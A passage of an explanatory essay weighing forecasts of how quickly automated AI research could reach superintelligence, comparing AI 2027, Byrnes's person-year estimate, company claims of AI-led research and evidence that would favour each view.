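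Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* examines what the largest speed-up would require. It puts the pace of AI research at the end of the scenario at about 2,500 times normal, enough to make a decade of progress in a day and a half. One way to reach that pace is to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, stop wasting half of them on bugs, and run them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the scenario would need something like all of them.

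Second Thoughts also doubts that an AI could become superhuman at everything without leaving the lab. When Waymo rented a car park next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle driverless taxis started honking at one another at night. The team evidently hadn't expected this and discovered it only by running a large service. If many skills depend on such surprises, the last stages would take calendar time however many AI researchers worked on them. Byrnes would be less worried by this example, because he defines superintelligence by how fast it can figure things out, so it wouldn't have to know about the honking in advance.

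In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with one that placed the first stage, the full automation of coding, three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

### Counting the missing breakthroughs

Some leading researchers describe the remaining work as the number of ideas still needed. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs in addition to larger models. This is close to Yudkowsky's guess of zero to two for superintelligence and lower than Carmack's half a dozen for human-level AI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun doesn't think adding a few ideas to language models will be enough. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy.

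These counts are hard to compare with Byrnes's estimate or with *AI 2027*, because a breakthrough doesn't take a fixed amount of work. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. If each of them spent six months on it, the breakthrough took four person-years. But many other researchers spent those years on designs that the transformer replaced, and nobody knew beforehand which team would succeed. The next breakthrough could take four person-years or tens of thousands, depending on whether one counts the work of people who don't find it.

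Someone who calls continual learning one missing breakthrough may also find later that it consists of five separate problems. Even if Hassabis and Byrnes agreed that one big idea is missing, they could still disagree about how much work would remain after its discovery. Byrnes expects almost none, but the transformer needed years of engineering and far more computing power before it led to today's models.

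### What a person-year means when AI does the research

Suppose an AI agent works for one hour on a task that would take a person eight, and a researcher then spends two hours correcting the result. We could reasonably measure how much research the AI did as the one hour it worked, the eight hours of human work it replaced, or the six hours left after subtracting the corrections. A company can choose whichever figure it likes.

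Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

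OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But someone still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

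These percentages are easy to misread as reductions in the remaining effort. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland object to treating this kind of calculation as an upper limit, because an AI that couldn't help run experiments but chose much better ones could more than double the pace, even if people still spent half their time running them. They are right in principle, but choosing good experiments seems to be what current systems do worst.

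The best independent evidence for this is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors, who knew the problems best, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample. Still, the agents did a lot of research if it is measured by hours replaced, even though they didn't produce an acceptable answer to either question.

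For *AI 2027*, the important question is whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep AI improving. Suppose that a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers find another 6%, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on. The gains would level off at a total of about 25%. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, the gains would continue until they reached some other limit, such as how good the software can get. Whether the gains continue in this way is the same question as whether the returns to research effort are above 1. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, so progress still depends on people and new chips, although AI already reduces the human labour needed for each advance.

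### Evidence that would favour each side

Progress in language models can't directly test Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years, because he made it for a different paradigm, brain-like AI. If language models reached superintelligence, he would be wrong about them and his estimate would matter much less, but it could still be right for a brain-like system that nobody had built.

The clearest evidence for his view would be a small team's success in training a system from scratch on a few chips, without relying on imitation of human text, and getting it to do something valuable that language models can't. He would be right if the same system then overtook the best people in most fields within two years, and the team's records showed no more than 30 person-years of work in between. But he thinks the developers might not release anything before they have a superintelligence, so outsiders could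 learn about it too late to prepare.

Weaker evidence could arrive sooner. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. If they still need people to rescue such projects after years of much larger budgets, his view that they lack something fundamental will look more plausible. This would support his estimate only indirectly, since finding the missing piece might still take a million person-years.

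Byrnes's view would be weakened if a brain-like system became useful and then got stuck far below human level at most things, or if the new paradigm first succeeded on a huge cluster or as an addition to a language model. Reasoning models are a partial precedent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to these models. The new training method behind them sped up progress, but it built on existing models, and about two years of further work by large teams hasn't produced superintelligence. That fits Greenblatt's expectations better than Byrnes's, although Byrnes doesn't consider reasoning models a new paradigm.

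*AI 2027* makes a more immediate prediction, that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast. A company whose superhuman coder made progress only one and a half times as fast would have good reason to doubt the later speed-ups of 25 and 250 times. A speed-up of five times or more with no increase in computing power would be strong evidence for the scenario.

AI companies could also test how much that machine labour speeds up research by giving some teams ten times as many agents as others but the same computing power. If the extra agents hardly helped, most of the 1.6 million person-years in *AI 2027* would be redundant, and the date of superintelligence would depend much more on the supply of chips.
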